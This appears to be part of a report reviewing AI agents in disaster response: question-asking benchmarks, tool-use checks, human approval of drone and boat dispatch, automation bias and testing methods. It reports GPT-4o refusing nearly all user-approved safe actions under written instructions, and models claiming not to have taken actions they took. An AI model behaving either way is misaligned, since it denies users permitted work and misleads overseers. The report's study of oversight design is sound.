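An agent that knows it lacks information still has to decide what to ask, and a question is worth asking only if the answer could change the agent's decision. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents choose their questions this way. Its benchmark, Ask2Decide, has 43 planning tasks, such as routing vehicles, rostering nurses and assigning crews.

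In each task, a simulated human operator knows facts that are missing from the agent's records. In one, the agent plans the morning's rides for two vehicles. The operator knows that vehicle 1 must be back by 10:00, which changes the best plan, and that vehicle 2 must be back by 10:40, which sounds just as important but does not change it. An exact solver for the planning problem calculates how much harm not knowing each fact could do. It uses the rule of smallest maximum regret, under which an agent that knew nothing about the care home would hold.

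| Model | Unworkable first plans | Learned facts that change the plan | Learned look-alike facts that don't | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58% | 52% | 41% | 8.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 79% | 39% | 32% | 3.9 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 81% | 43% | 38% | 5.9 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 98% | 3% | 0% | 0.6 |

When Tang and colleagues gave the models all the facts at the start, only 5 to 28% of the models' plans were unworkable. The models could therefore solve most of the problems but did not find out enough about them. They learned the important facts only slightly more often than the unimportant ones.

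Asking more questions did not make GPT-6.1 Sol better at picking out the facts that mattered. On the 17 tasks of the second-largest size, it asked about 11 questions per task, more than at any smaller size, and learned 37% of the facts that mattered and 39% of the similar-looking facts that did not. A disaster-response agent with the same weakness would spend a duty officer's time on calls to care homes whose answers could not change the decision.

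The agents could revise a rejected plan up to twice, which reduced GPT-6.1 Sol's share of unworkable plans from 58% to 42%. The share fell from 98% to 58% for GLM-5.3 Flash, which asked almost no questions. In a planning office, trial and error can therefore partly make up for not asking. During a flood, however, an agent might learn that its plan is unworkable only when a crew reports that the road to the care home is under water.

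Tang and colleagues also had 19 people play the operator in 79 sessions. After a wrong plan, people left out the fact that would have corrected it in 43% of their replies, often saying only that the plan was wrong. A standard language model playing the operator left it out in 7%. The researchers adjusted their simulated operator to behave more like people before they tested the four models. A benchmark with a very helpful simulated user would probably overestimate how well an agent can recover from a wrong plan, especially if the real operator is busy carrying residents upstairs.

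The test is harder than real life in one respect, because the operator answers only questions about a particular object. An agent gains nothing by asking whether there is anything else it should know, while a dispatcher who asks this may learn something important. Each model attempted each task only once, and Tang and colleagues describe the benchmark as ongoing work.

These four models are newer than those Liu and colleagues tested, so failing to obtain necessary information is not just a weakness of older models. The two benchmarks' scores can't be compared directly because the tasks are so different. A model that reliably stops when it finds a contradiction could still be bad at choosing a question.

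### Checks that run before the action

If a model can't be relied on to stop, the software that carries out its actions can do some of the stopping. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, propose three checks that run each time an agent tries to use a tool:

- Does the request contain every detail that the tool requires? If not, the agent has to ask for the missing one.
- Can the software confirm the situation the action depends on? It tries up to five times, half a second apart, and then hands the matter to a person.
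- Has the user clearly approved this action? A separate language model decides this from the conversation, without seeing the agent's own reasoning.

The model can't override the checks because they are outside it. Each pause also leaves a record of what information was missing, so a duty officer can tell a deliberate stop from a fault.

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian tested the checks in 144 simulated scenarios from personnel work and server administration. The agent should have stopped in 120 of them and gone ahead in the other 24. They compared the checks with written instructions to the model and with no policy on stopping. The table shows five of the seven models. Each cell gives the share of dangerous actions stopped, followed by the share of safe actions carried out.

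| Model | No policy | Written instructions | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53%, 79% | 83%, 4% | 90%, 92% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 68%, 71% | 78%, 79% | 90%, 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62%, 29% | 76%, 8% | 90%, 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80%, 46% | 82%, 63% | 91%, 92% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51%, 92% | 63%, 83% | 88%, 75% |

Written instructions affected the models very differently. They made GPT-4o refuse 23 of the 24 safe actions, even though the user had approved them, but made GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro both safer and more useful. These results and the failed disclosure instruction in the weather study are good reasons to measure an instruction's effect on each model before relying on it.

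The checks stopped the most dangerous actions with every model. They also let most models carry out more safe actions than before, but with Llama 3.1 8B the share of safe actions carried out fell from 92% to 75%. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian suggest that in the dangerous cases not counted as stopped, the agent refused on its own, without trying to use the tool. If so, the true prevention rate was above 90%.

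However, the test favoured the checks, because every dangerous scenario lacked a detail, a confirmation or an approval, which are exactly the things the checks screen for. There were only 24 safe scenarios, so each one changes the score by about four percentage points. The newest models in the test were Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini.

For the boat in the river town, similar checks could require an exact address, a gauge reading less than 20 minutes old and the time someone last confirmed that people were inside. These checks would catch an agent that dispatches the boat first and objects afterwards, but not a precise but wrong address or three copies of one picture entered as three sources. Like any other abstention, a blocked dispatch also needs a time limit and a default action.

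## Which actions should need a person's approval?

An action should need a person's approval if that person is likely to catch a mistake and the mistake would do more harm than the wait. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent proposes sending the river town's last boat to the wrong place one time in ten, and that each such error does 5 units of harm. A duty officer who checks carefully and catches 80% of the errors prevents an average of 0.4 units of harm per proposal (0.1 × 0.8 × 5). If waiting for the officer does 0.1 units of harm, approval is worthwhile. If the officer approves by habit and catches only 10% of the errors, approval prevents 0.05 units and does more harm than good. If the agent is only proposing to add a mark to a screen, where an error might do 0.05 units of harm, even a careful check prevents only 0.004 units at the same error rate.

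Approval therefore makes most sense for actions that are hard to undo, but its value also depends on how well the approver can check.

### A prototype that asks before every flight

Two Danish research projects share a prototype that lets one operator direct several drones in ordinary language. NAMUR is for search and rescue and firefighting, and PERSIST is for monitoring sites such as power plants. Merritt, Jarabo-Peñas and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI for Safety-critical Multi-drone Systems*, describe the five agents that divide the work:

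- The Coordinator works out what the operator wants and splits the command into steps.
- The Events Agent keeps track of scheduled tasks, such as returning all drones to base at 18:00.
- The Spatial Agent finds places on a digital map and knows where the drones and responders are.
- The Swarm Agent chooses the drones and prepares the request to move them.
- The Summarizer writes a short account of what the system did and stores it.

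If an operator asks for a search of the eastern tree line, the Spatial Agent looks up the coordinates and the Swarm Agent picks a drone. The operator then confirms the proposed action before the drone flies. Every request from the Swarm Agent needs this confirmation because, unlike a map lookup, it moves a machine. Conventional software calculates distances and plans movements, so a language model's error can send a drone to the wrong place but can't corrupt the calculations.

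The stored summaries let the system interpret a follow-up such as "now move it to the nearest safe landing zone". If a summary names the wrong drone, the next proposal may too, and the operator has to notice one wrong number to catch the error. If an operator confirms an 18:00 flight at noon, smoke or a rescue helicopter may be in the area by 18:00, so the system should ask for confirmation again shortly before take-off.

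Merritt and colleagues drew on work with Danish and Spanish emergency services and have demonstrated the prototype with real drones and ground robots. The prototype shows that such a design is possible. However, they report no error rates, approval times or workload measurements, so their work doesn't show how well operators catch mistakes with it.

### When a search drone continues, asks or hands over

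CAIRN, a system from the University of Notre Dame, needs a person's approval less often. Its drones search for a missing person and can change their own plans when they find a clue. *Cognitive Guardrails for Open-World Decision Making in Autonomous Drone Swarms* (Cleland-Huang, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues, 2025) explains the rules that limit these changes.

CAIRN gives each of five search strategies a probability of leading to the missing person. It then takes into account the entropy of these probabilities, which measures how evenly they are spread. The standard formula multiplies each probability by its base-2 logarithm, adds up the results and reverses the sign. Entropy is 0 if one strategy has 100%, and 2.32 if all five are equally likely. The table shows the researchers' two examples, with the entropy calculated from that formula.

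| | Clear favourite | No clear favourite |
|---|---|---|
| Region around the last known position | 65% | 23% |
| Waterways | 12% | 22% |
| Trails | 10% | 22% |
| Shelters | 8% | 21% |
| Contours | 5% | 12% |
| Entropy | 1.61 | 2.29 |
| What a drone may do alone | Follow the favourite or switch to it | Switch among the top four, and tell the operator |
| When it must ask | Before switching to any other strategy | Before switching to contours |

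A drone therefore has more freedom when CAIRN is less certain. That is reasonable if the four strategies are about equally good, because choosing the wrong one does little harm. But the probabilities can also be nearly equal because CAIRN has no useful information, and in that case an operator might know something that would settle the choice.

In the researchers' example of a strong clue, finding a missing girl's red hat in a lake multiplies the weight of the waterways strategy by 1.8, and the software then rescales the weights of all five strategies to total 100%. In the table's case with a clear favourite, this would raise waterways from 12% to only about 20%, so a drone would still have to ask before switching. It would take three such clues to make waterways the favourite. A child's hat in the water is probably much stronger evidence than that, so the operator's ability to approve the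 switch is especially important.

CAIRN also compares the resources an action would use with its expected benefit. A drone can make a two-minute detour to inspect a red object in a tree without approval. If a detour would use too many resources, the drone puts the picture and location in a queue. Either a person or the central planning software can then approve the detour, so a person doesn't always make the decision.

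Three language-model advisers check plans for safety, ethical and legal problems, and an operator decides if the advisers cannot agree. If the same underlying model produces all three opinions, agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among three human experts. Hard limits on altitude, distance, permitted areas and battery reserve apply whatever the language model recommends.

Cleland-Huang and colleagues tested CAIRN in simulation with seven types of missing person, 20 clues and three locations. In the search they describe most fully, a drone found the hat, an operator approved switching the search to the water, and another drone then found the girl on the shore. They did not compare CAIRN with an ordinary grid search, and they set many of its probabilities by hand.

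Each stage that used the language model took 30 to 45 seconds, so running the five reasoning stages in sequence would take two and a half to four minutes. If an operator is watching, a ten-second approval would add little to that.

### What an approver can contribute

People can catch errors that a language model makes inconsistently. Cleland-Huang and colleagues asked a model twice whether a damaged blue bicycle was relevant to the search for a cyclist on a red one, and it answered yes once and no once. Anyone who had read the missing cyclist's description could have corrected the wrong answer.

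Approvers may also know things the data leaves out, such as that a care home moved its residents last week. SAPEA's *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency and Crisis Management* (2025), a review for the European Commission, concludes that AI works best on well-defined, data-heavy tasks such as environmental monitoring and damage assessment from satellite images. It also concludes that AI is poorly suited to new situations, situations without suitable training data, and moral choices. Ordering an evacuation may involve all three.

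Approval also makes someone accountable. *Practitioner Perspectives and the Potential of AI in Emergency Management* (Greenberg and Anderson, 2026) sets out the principle that public officials remain accountable for decisions based on AI outputs. It bases this principle on workshops and interviews that Aspen Digital held with 49 people from 37 US organisations between December 2025 and March 2026. One city is building dispatch software that sends notifications automatically after a person approves them.

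Approvers can reasonably be held responsible for a decision only if they had a fair chance to see what was wrong with it. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a report on drone swarms in crisis work, warns of a "moral crumple zone", in which the operator nearest the system gets the blame for its failures. It points out that software has already filtered, combined and ranked what the operator sees. A duty officer whose screen shows "care home flooding, 90%" cannot tell that the three posts behind the figure are copies. The approval screen should show the original reports, any conflicts between them, what else the boat could do and how soon the decision is needed.

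### Delay, overload and approval by habit

Even a short check can cause long delays if an agent asks for approval too often. Suppose proposals arrive at random and an officer needs one minute on average to check each. A standard queueing formula then gives an average time from proposal to decision of 3 minutes at 40 proposals an hour and 10 minutes at 54. At 60 or more, the queue keeps growing. If the officer reviews only the ten most consequential proposals each hour, the average falls to 1.2 minutes.

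Requiring a person to approve every action could prevent an agent from acting overnight, because many agencies do not have an officer to spare. More than half of local emergency management agencies in the United States have at most one full-time employee, and nearly a quarter have no dedicated staff, according to figures that Greenberg and Anderson cite.

Approvers may also agree too readily because of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did a labelling task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, and when they had a more favourable view of AI. An approval screen that requires one click to approve but a long form to reject would probably encourage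 the same mistake.

Such findings may overstate automation bias among experienced responders. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online crowd workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise. The bias was much weaker or absent in the studies that tested experts on their own kind of work. Experience may also matter within a profession. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathology, cites earlier research in which less experienced physicians were more likely to change their diagnosis when software gave a different one. Participants in the AIDE workshops similarly worried that junior staff would miss a language model's errors.

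Time pressure has no consistent effect on how much people rely on automation. *Stuck on Suggestions* cites one study in which people relied on it more when they had little time and another in which they relied on it less. None of these experiments involved dispatching crews or ordering evacuations, so they can't show how often a duty officer would make mistakes during a flood.

An agency could measure how its own officers respond to right and wrong proposals. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) has a suitable design. People have 7 or 10 seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile. They record their answer, receive a recommendation that may be right or wrong, and can then change their answer. An exercise could follow the same steps with boat dispatches, and measure how often officers abandon a correct decision and how often they reject a wrong proposal. These rates would replace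 the invented 80% and 10% in the opening example.

Better summaries might reduce the workload, but the evidence is thin. Pizzini, Rukundo and Chataigner (2026), in *From Data to Decisions*, report that in pilot tests an AI "situation room" reduced cognitive overload while analysts stayed involved at critical stages. They work for the aid organisation that built it and give no figures. Merritt and colleagues warn that strong alerts can improve short-term performance but narrow operators' attention, so that they lose sight of the wider situation.

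### Did software decide better than experienced people?

If software made better decisions than people, requiring a person's approval could make results worse. *Structured AI Decision-Making in Disaster Management* (Dcruz, Zolotas and colleagues, 2025) claims that its system was 38.93% more accurate than human operators. That is the relative gain. The system was right 88% of the time and the operators 63.34%, a difference of about 25 percentage points.

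The 61 "operators" were 30 volunteers, 19 disaster victims and 12 "stakeholders" (people involved in rescue or relief operations), so most were not professional decision makers. The researchers recruited them through social media and personal contacts. Stakeholders were right 65.2% of the time and victims 65.8%, which suggests that professional experience helped little with the task.

Nobody in the study had to dispatch a crew or order an evacuation. Each scenario consisted of five labelling questions:

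1. Is this tweet, with its picture, informative about a disaster?
2. What kind of humanitarian information does it contain?
3. How severe is the damage in it?
4. Does this satellite image show damage?
5. Does this drone image show a destroyed building?

The system's training software picked the material for each question at random, so the five items in a scenario did not all describe the same disaster. When the system requested more data, it received another random item rather than a closer look at the same one.

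The researchers took the correct answers from the labels in three existing datasets, after merging some categories. As a result, slight damage counted as "little or no damage" in a tweet, "major damage" in a satellite image and "no damage" in a drone image. The software learned these conventions from thousands of labelled examples, while the people had a short tutorial and did not see the confidence scores that the software used.

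The structure named in the study's title accounts for only 6 points of the 25-point difference, because a simple rule that always chose the image or text classifier's most likely answer was already right 82% of the time.

Dcruz and colleagues also claim 60.94% greater stability for their system, but the gain probably comes from how they calculated it. They compare a standard deviation of 0.3841 for the simple rule with 0.15 for their system. Single right-or-wrong answers at 82% accuracy have a standard deviation of 0.3841. Averaging five independent answers at 88% accuracy gives about 0.15, even if the system is no more stable.

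Two other results are inconsistent. The researchers report a perfect score of 5 in 1,736 of 1,809 scenarios, but an average score of only 1.4. On their stated scale of −5 to 5, that many perfect scores would make the average at least about 4.6.

The paper attributes errors among the people who completed the most scenarios to disaster fatigue, but it looked at only one person in each group. The stakeholder who completed 18 scenarios was less accurate than other stakeholders, while the volunteer who completed 17 was slightly more accurate than other volunteers. This is too little evidence to say how workload affects an operator.

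The study shows that trained software can reproduce a dataset's labels better than people who are new to those labels. It does not support letting software dispatch crews without approval, especially since the drone-image classifier found only 47% of the destroyed buildings. Dcruz and colleagues consider safety mechanisms essential for irreversible decisions.

### When the supervisor can't be reached

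A disaster may cut the connection between an agent and its supervisor just when the agent needs approval. Losing the connection may also disable the agent. *AI and the Future of Emergency Management* (Jensen, Riposo and colleagues, 2026) identified 1,179 AI products that might be useful in emergencies and found that most need technical integration that assumes continuous internet access. In the planned version of CAIRN for real drones, the language model and the search probabilities are on a ground computer. A drone that loses its link would therefore lose contact with its supervisor and much of its ability to interpret clues.

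The agency should decide beforehand what the agent may do in that situation. The table shows a possible agreement for the river town.

| Action | Normal permission | If nobody can be reached |
|---|---|---|
| Mark the care home on the screen | No approval | Store the mark and send it when the link returns |
| Fly a drone over the street | No approval within an agreed area | Stay within that area, then return while the battery reserve is intact |
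| Send a boat team to move residents upstairs | Duty officer | Try a deputy; after ten minutes, send the team if the chance of flooding is still above the agreed threshold |
| Warn the district | Duty officer | Try the regional centre; send a prepared message only if the gauge passes an agreed level |
| Evacuate the district | Senior official | Do not order it; keep trying to reach an official |

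These defaults differ because holding back is not always safe. A drone can usually fly home, but keeping a boat at the station may leave people in rising water. The boat team can also judge the situation for itself when it arrives, which gives some protection if the agent is wrong.

Even flying home requires planning. Suppose a drone can fly for 40 minutes, needs 8 minutes to reach the search area and must keep 5 minutes in reserve. It can search for 19 minutes before it has to start the 8-minute return. A headwind on the way back would leave less time to search, so the drone should keep recalculating how long the return will take. A straight route home may also cross smoke or a helicopter's path, so the operator should set a safe route and altitude before take-off.

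Losing contact should never give an agent permissions that nobody agreed to in advance. Otherwise, someone could get around the approval rule by jamming the radio. Approvals should also expire. If an officer approves a boat for 20:00 and contact fails until 20:40, the agent should not treat the old approval as covering the new conditions.

The agent needs a log that works without a connection. For each action, the log should record the time, the reports it was based on, the estimated probability, the attempts to reach a person and the rule that allowed the action. The software that carries out the action should write the log, because language models sometimes take an action and then report that they did not, as the tests with paired tasks showed. The Summarizer's account would help a busy operator but should not replace the log.

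When the link returns, the agent should first exchange logs with the control room and check whether a person has already sent another crew. The agent may also receive many delayed reports at that point. PNNL, a US national laboratory, says AI in emergency management needs procedures for sudden access to past data, as well as audits and incident response.

### What the law and official guidance require

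The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, classes emergency systems as high-risk if they evaluate and classify emergency calls, dispatch police, firefighters or medical aid, or set the priority of those dispatches. A tool like the one that sorts calls in New Orleans would probably count as high-risk in the EU. An amendment in July 2026 postponed the duties for these systems to 2 December 2027.

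The Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can understand a system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its output and stop it. The systems must also record events automatically. The Act does not require a person to approve each dispatch. Its entry on emergency calls and dispatch does not mention damage maps or search drones, so how the Act applies to a call centre is clearer than how it applies to a system such as CAIRN. SAPEA suggests that the EU clarify who is legally responsible when operations cross borders or involve private companies.

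An April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office, M-25-21, requires human oversight when US federal agencies use AI as a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on safety. It does not bind the cities and counties that run most emergency call centres.

The AIDE initiative offers these local agencies voluntary guidance. Greenberg and Anderson recommend that a person validate AI output before anyone acts on it. Requiring this for every action would rule out the automatic earthquake alerts that people on the West Coast already receive. The initiative's main report, *AI for Disasters + Emergencies* (2026), instead lists when human review is essential as a question for future research. The Markle Foundation, which launched the initiative, plans training, a practical handbook and trials with a small group of agencies.

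A local agency can't assume that a product already has suitable limits. Jensen and colleagues found that AI products rarely come with verifiable assurance about how they are governed. Before buying a product, the agency should write its own list of actions that need approval and have the supplier show that the software blocks them when nobody answers a request for approval.

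## How can such an agent be tested before an emergency?

An agency can test a disaster-response agent on records of past disasters, then in simulations and exercises with responders, and finally on live reports without letting it act. Each stage can expose faults that the earlier ones miss. Some doubt will remain, because disasters are rare and the facts needed to check the agent's answers are often missing.

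### Why disasters make poor tests

The river town has five floods on record. An agent might handle all five in a test and still fail in a sixth if debris blocks a bridge or a new gauge sends its readings in a different format. Records from other towns help, but their rivers rise at different speeds.

Ground truth can take months to collect, and responders mostly collect it in the places they visited. Suppose an agent sends crews to 20 of 200 buildings, and people need help in 15 of them. The five false alarms are easy to count, but nobody knows how many of the other 180 buildings had people who needed help. Inspectors could visit a random 30 of those 180 afterwards. If people had needed help in 2 of the 30, the agent probably missed about 12 buildings and found 15 out of 27, or 56%.

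The action that nobody took is even harder to judge. If staff carry the residents upstairs and the ground floor then floods, the move clearly helped, but there is no record of who would have been hurt without it. Testers therefore have to assign a harm to each outcome in advance, as in the cost–loss rule, and work out what each choice would have led to.

### Six measures from one set of results

Suppose a tester replays 100 evenings at care homes near rivers. The only available action is to move the residents upstairs, which does 1 unit of harm and prevents 5 units if the home floods. The results are invented.

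| Agent's stated probability of flooding | What the agent did | Evenings | Flooded | Dry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Had the residents moved | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| 40% | Handed the decision to a duty officer | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| 5% | Held | 80 | 4 | 76 |

The next table gives six measures of this performance.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | Floods on which the agent acted in time, divided by all floods | 7/15 = 47% |
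| False-alarm ratio | Actions with no flood, divided by all actions | 3/10 = 30% |
| Brier score | Average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a flood, 0 for none) | 0.084 |
| Lead time | Time between the action and the arrival of the water | 40 minutes on average |
| Share deferred | Cases handed to a person, divided by all cases | 10% |
| Total cost-weighted loss | Sum of the harm over all 100 evenings | 40 units |

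A Brier score of 0 is perfect. When the agent gives an 80% chance of a flood, that evening adds (1 − 0.8)², or 0.04, to the sum if there is a flood and 0.8², or 0.64, if there isn't. Because most evenings are dry, even an agent that gave 0% every time would score 0.15, which looks low. The score should therefore be compared with that of a simple alternative. An agent that gave 15% every evening, the share of evenings with a flood, would score about 0.13. This agent's score is lower, so its probabilities are informative.

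The average lead time can look adequate even when one action came too late. Suppose moving a home's residents takes 15 minutes and the seven lead times were 80, 60, 45, 30, 25, 20 and 20 minutes, an average of 40. All seven moves would have finished in time. If the first lead time had been 95 minutes and the last only 5, the average would still be 40, but the last home would be a miss.

The loss of 40 units has three parts. The ten moves did 10 units of harm, and the four floods on which the agent held did 20. The ten handovers account for the other 10. They took up 2 units' worth of the officer's time, assuming 0.2 units each, and they included four other floods. The officer had the residents moved in time in three of these, which adds 3 units, and too late in the fourth, which adds 5.

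### When deferring looks free

A tester might not count what happens after the agent hands a case to a person, reasoning that the decision is then that person's. The table shows how much this choice changes the comparison between four agents. In this example, the last agent hands all 100 cases to the officer, who is so overloaded that only 6 of the 15 floods get a response in time.

| Agent | False alarms | Misses | Loss if counting stops at the handover | Loss counted to the end |
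|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent above | 3 | 4 | 30 | 40 |
| Always holds | 0 | 15 | 75 | 75 |
| Always moves the residents | 85 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always defers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 71 |

The agent that always defers looks perfect if the test stops counting losses at the handover, but its total loss is only slightly lower than that of an agent that never acts. Leaving out deferred cases also makes the first agent look better than it is, raising its detection rate from 47% to 64% (7 of 11).

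AgentAbstain's paired tasks give no credit to an agent that refuses everything. A loss total can go further by also counting the officer's time, but it requires a realistic estimate of how many cases an officer can handle. An agency can get that estimate only by including its own officers in the test.

### Three benchmarks for disaster work

CrisisFACTS, a task at the annual Text Retrieval Conference, tests whether software can summarise a stream of reports. *Where did you get that?* (2025) compares the task to the work of an analyst at FEMA, the US emergency agency, who must report on a fire or flood while it is still going on. According to *DQNC2S* (2024), the 2022 edition covered eight events, with timestamped text from Twitter, Reddit, Facebook and news sites. Hurricane Florence alone had 180,286 pieces of text over 15 days. For each event, the software gets about 50 questions that matter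 to emergency responders and must summarise each day's most important answers.

Early language models included few of the important facts in their summaries. *Multi-Query Focused Disaster Summarization via Instruction-Based Prompting* (2024) reports an average recall of about 8% for the ten events of the 2023 edition, and about 16% for its own best method. Newer models may do much better. A test based on daily summaries also leaves out much of what a disaster-response agent needs to do. The agent scores no higher for detecting a broken levee at nine in the morning than at eleven at night, and it never has to choose an action.

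*DisastQA* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, January 2026) is closer to the problem of unreliable evidence. It tested 20 models on 2,000 multiple-choice and 1,000 open-ended questions about eight types of disaster. The models answered each question from memory, then with the passage that contained the answer, and then with that passage shuffled among four others that were plausible but did not answer the question. The table shows the share of multiple-choice questions that four of the models got right.

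| Model | From memory | Right passage among five | Right passage alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 93.1% | 96.7% | 99.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 92.2% | 95.4% | 96.7% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 88.7% | 96.3% | 99.7% |
| Gemma-7B | 80.3% | 89.8% | 98.1% |

The extra passages lowered the 20 models' accuracy by 1 to 8 percentage points, and every model still did better with five passages than from memory. The paper's abstract therefore overstates the loss of accuracy when it claims that performance "degrades sharply under realistic noise". The increase in errors is more worrying. GPT-5.2 got 7 of the 2,000 questions wrong with the right passage alone and 66 wrong with all five.

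For a sample of 200 open-ended questions, people checked which of the necessary facts each answer contained. GPT-5.2 included 93.5% of the facts when given five passages and 94.6% when given only the right passage. Two older models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemma-7B, included slightly fewer facts with five passages than with none.

DisastQA always supplies the right passage, and its multiple-choice part doesn't let a model answer that it doesn't know. A high score therefore doesn't show what a model would do in the hardest case, when no report settles the question. For example, a duty officer who asks whether the road to the care home is open may have five inconclusive reports.

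*DisasterBench* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, May 2026), the same team's second benchmark, tests planning. The team gave 14 models descriptions of 26 software tools for jobs such as forecasting rain, estimating flood depth and assessing building damage. Many are easy to confuse, such as one that finds objects in fog and another that finds them in low light. Each of the 233 tasks requires a plan of one to nine steps, with the right tools in the right order and each output passed to the right place.

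Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, with 73% of its plans matching the reference plan exactly. It was nearly perfect on one-step plans but got only 53 to 61% of four-step plans right, depending on how it was told to plan. If errors at each step were independent, those scores would mean it got 85 to 88% of individual steps right. That is well below its one-step score, so longer plans seem to make each step harder as well as adding more chances to fail.

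Choosing the wrong tool was the most common first error under four of the five planning methods. Telling a model to reason before answering sometimes worsened its results. DeepSeek-V3.2 fell from 58% to 36%, mostly because it passed the wrong inputs or outputs between tools. Based on a separate test that enforced the output format through the software interface, Chen and colleagues blamed a conflict between free-form reasoning and the strict format.

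Requiring an exact match may reject a different plan that would have worked. But DisasterBench is easier than an emergency in one important way, because the models only write plans and nothing runs. No tool fails halfway through, and no new report makes the plan obsolete.

### Replaying a past disaster

A replay test runs the agent on the recorded data of a past event as if it were live. The tester has to release each report at the time it became available, which may be much later than the time it describes. In a replay of the Valencia flood, for example, an agent that relies on the basin authority's emails should receive nothing about the Poyo's rise between 16:13 and 18:43. A second run could include the public website's readings, and comparing the two runs would show how much lead time those readings add.

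The agent must also have no access to what people learned later. That means blocking web searches and removing corrections that officials added to the data afterwards. A language model's training data may still include accounts of a famous disaster, so the best test events are those that happened after that data ended.

Most of the recordings should come from ordinary nights, because most false alarms in use happen then. Fadurudeen's replay of severe-weather alerts included quiet cases, and in some versions the quiet cases exposed far more errors than the dangerous ones. The tester should also keep some events back until the end, unlike Google's researchers, who changed their software after the 2023 earthquake in Türkiye and then replayed the same earthquake.

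A recording does not change in response to the agent's decisions. If the agent rings the night manager and nobody rang her on the real evening, the tester can count the call as a reasonable check but cannot know what it would have revealed. If the agent sends the boat somewhere else, the recorded radio messages will still describe the boat's original journey.

### Replaying it with something wrong

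The tester can then deliberately damage the recording and compare the results with those from the undamaged run. None of the three benchmarks does this with a live stream of reports. The table lists some suggested tests for the river town.

| Change to the recording | Good response | Sign of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Remove all gauge readings after a fast rise | Treat the silence as a possible sign of flooding | The last reading stays on the screen as if it were current |
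| Delay emergency calls by 20 minutes | Use the time at which the caller saw the water | An old observation replaces a newer one |
| Add two reworded copies of a post | Leave the estimate unchanged | The probability jumps from 49% to 90% |
| Add a fabricated picture of the care home | Look for an independent view | The last boat leaves at once |
| Make three linked sensors fail together, as in ShakeAlert's false alert in Nevada | Count them as one source | The agent reports agreement between three sources |

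The number of possible tests grows quickly with the number of report streams damaged at once. If a tester can remove, delay or contaminate each of ten streams, there are 30 ways to damage one stream and 405 ways to damage two. Software can run all of these tests overnight, but people still have to decide what the right response would be in each, so it makes sense to begin with faults that have already happened.

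One part of the DARPA Triage Challenge comes close to a test with data streams removed. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, asked teams to predict from trauma-centre data which patients would need a life-saving intervention. To win a prize in 2025, a program had to beat a baseline and meet thresholds for sensitivity (the share of patients needing an intervention that it flagged), specificity (the share of other patients it left unflagged) and lead time, according to DARPA's *Data competition*.

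DARPA's *Three Years, Three Events* gives the scores for programs run with detailed health records, with basic records, and with vital signs alone. The winning program, from the team MSAI, scored 25.9 with detailed records and 25.5 with vital signs alone. Coordinated Robotics, in second place, dropped from 26.4 to 24.4, losing its narrow lead over MSAI. LENS, in fifth, rose from 18.5 to 21.9. More data can evidently make a program worse, though the runs may have differed in other ways.

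### Simulating people who respond

In a simulation, the agent's actions can have consequences. If it sends the only boat east, the boat is no longer available in the west, and a simulated night manager can answer the phone. The weakness is that someone has to decide how the simulated people behave. Tang and colleagues compared a language model playing a human operator with real people and found that the model tends to be too helpful.

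Li, Das and Shirado (2025), in *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?*, report on 16 months of work with a university's emergency planners. Their simulation used language models to imitate a crowd. It did not test a disaster-response agent, and is useful here mainly as evidence of what planners are willing to trust.

In the first version of the simulation, 100 students passed on messages about a campus lockdown. The planners cared about misinformation but doubted that the simulation would help, because much of the real conversation in an emergency takes place in private channels and they had no way to check the simulation against it. The researchers therefore switched to simulating an evacuation of the stadium where the university holds its graduation ceremony, which takes place every year and which anyone can watch.

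The planners found the next version, with 500 students, too abstract because it had no narrow aisles, volunteers or people with limited mobility. They began to use the simulation once it had these features and 3,000 people. One planner noticed that crowds formed well short of the exits, where students heading for distant gates ran into each other, and thought about where to put volunteers. The team showed recordings of the simulation to volunteers in training.

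Li and colleagues then watched the real ceremony in May 2025 and found that more than half of those present were family and friends, and that the worst congestion formed where students went to meet them. The simulation had included only students, so the researchers added families and increased the total to almost 13,000 people. The planners judged that the simulation's ordinary crowd movements matched their experience.

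In the final version, moving the volunteers around made little difference in a severe-weather evacuation. Opening an unused exit in the north-west corner cut the time it took 80% of the crowd to leave by 23%. The planners sent that proposal for a feasibility review. They immediately adopted two others: training volunteers to direct distant groups as well as nearby ones, and having separate procedures for different emergencies.

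The planners were more interested in a shared picture they could criticise and use for training than in a forecast. The study does not show that the forecasts are right, because the researchers checked the simulation against people leaving a ceremony in no danger, and people escaping from a bomb threat may behave very differently. The planners' trust in the routine case carried over to the emergencies, which nobody had been able to check. An agency that tests its agent in such a simulation also risks trusting unchecked results for emergencies.

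### Exercises with real people

An exercise exposes the agent to mud, smoke, poor radio links and tired responders. In the DARPA Triage Challenge, a well-documented example, teams sent drones and ground robots into mock disasters over three years to locate casualties and assess their injuries without touching them.

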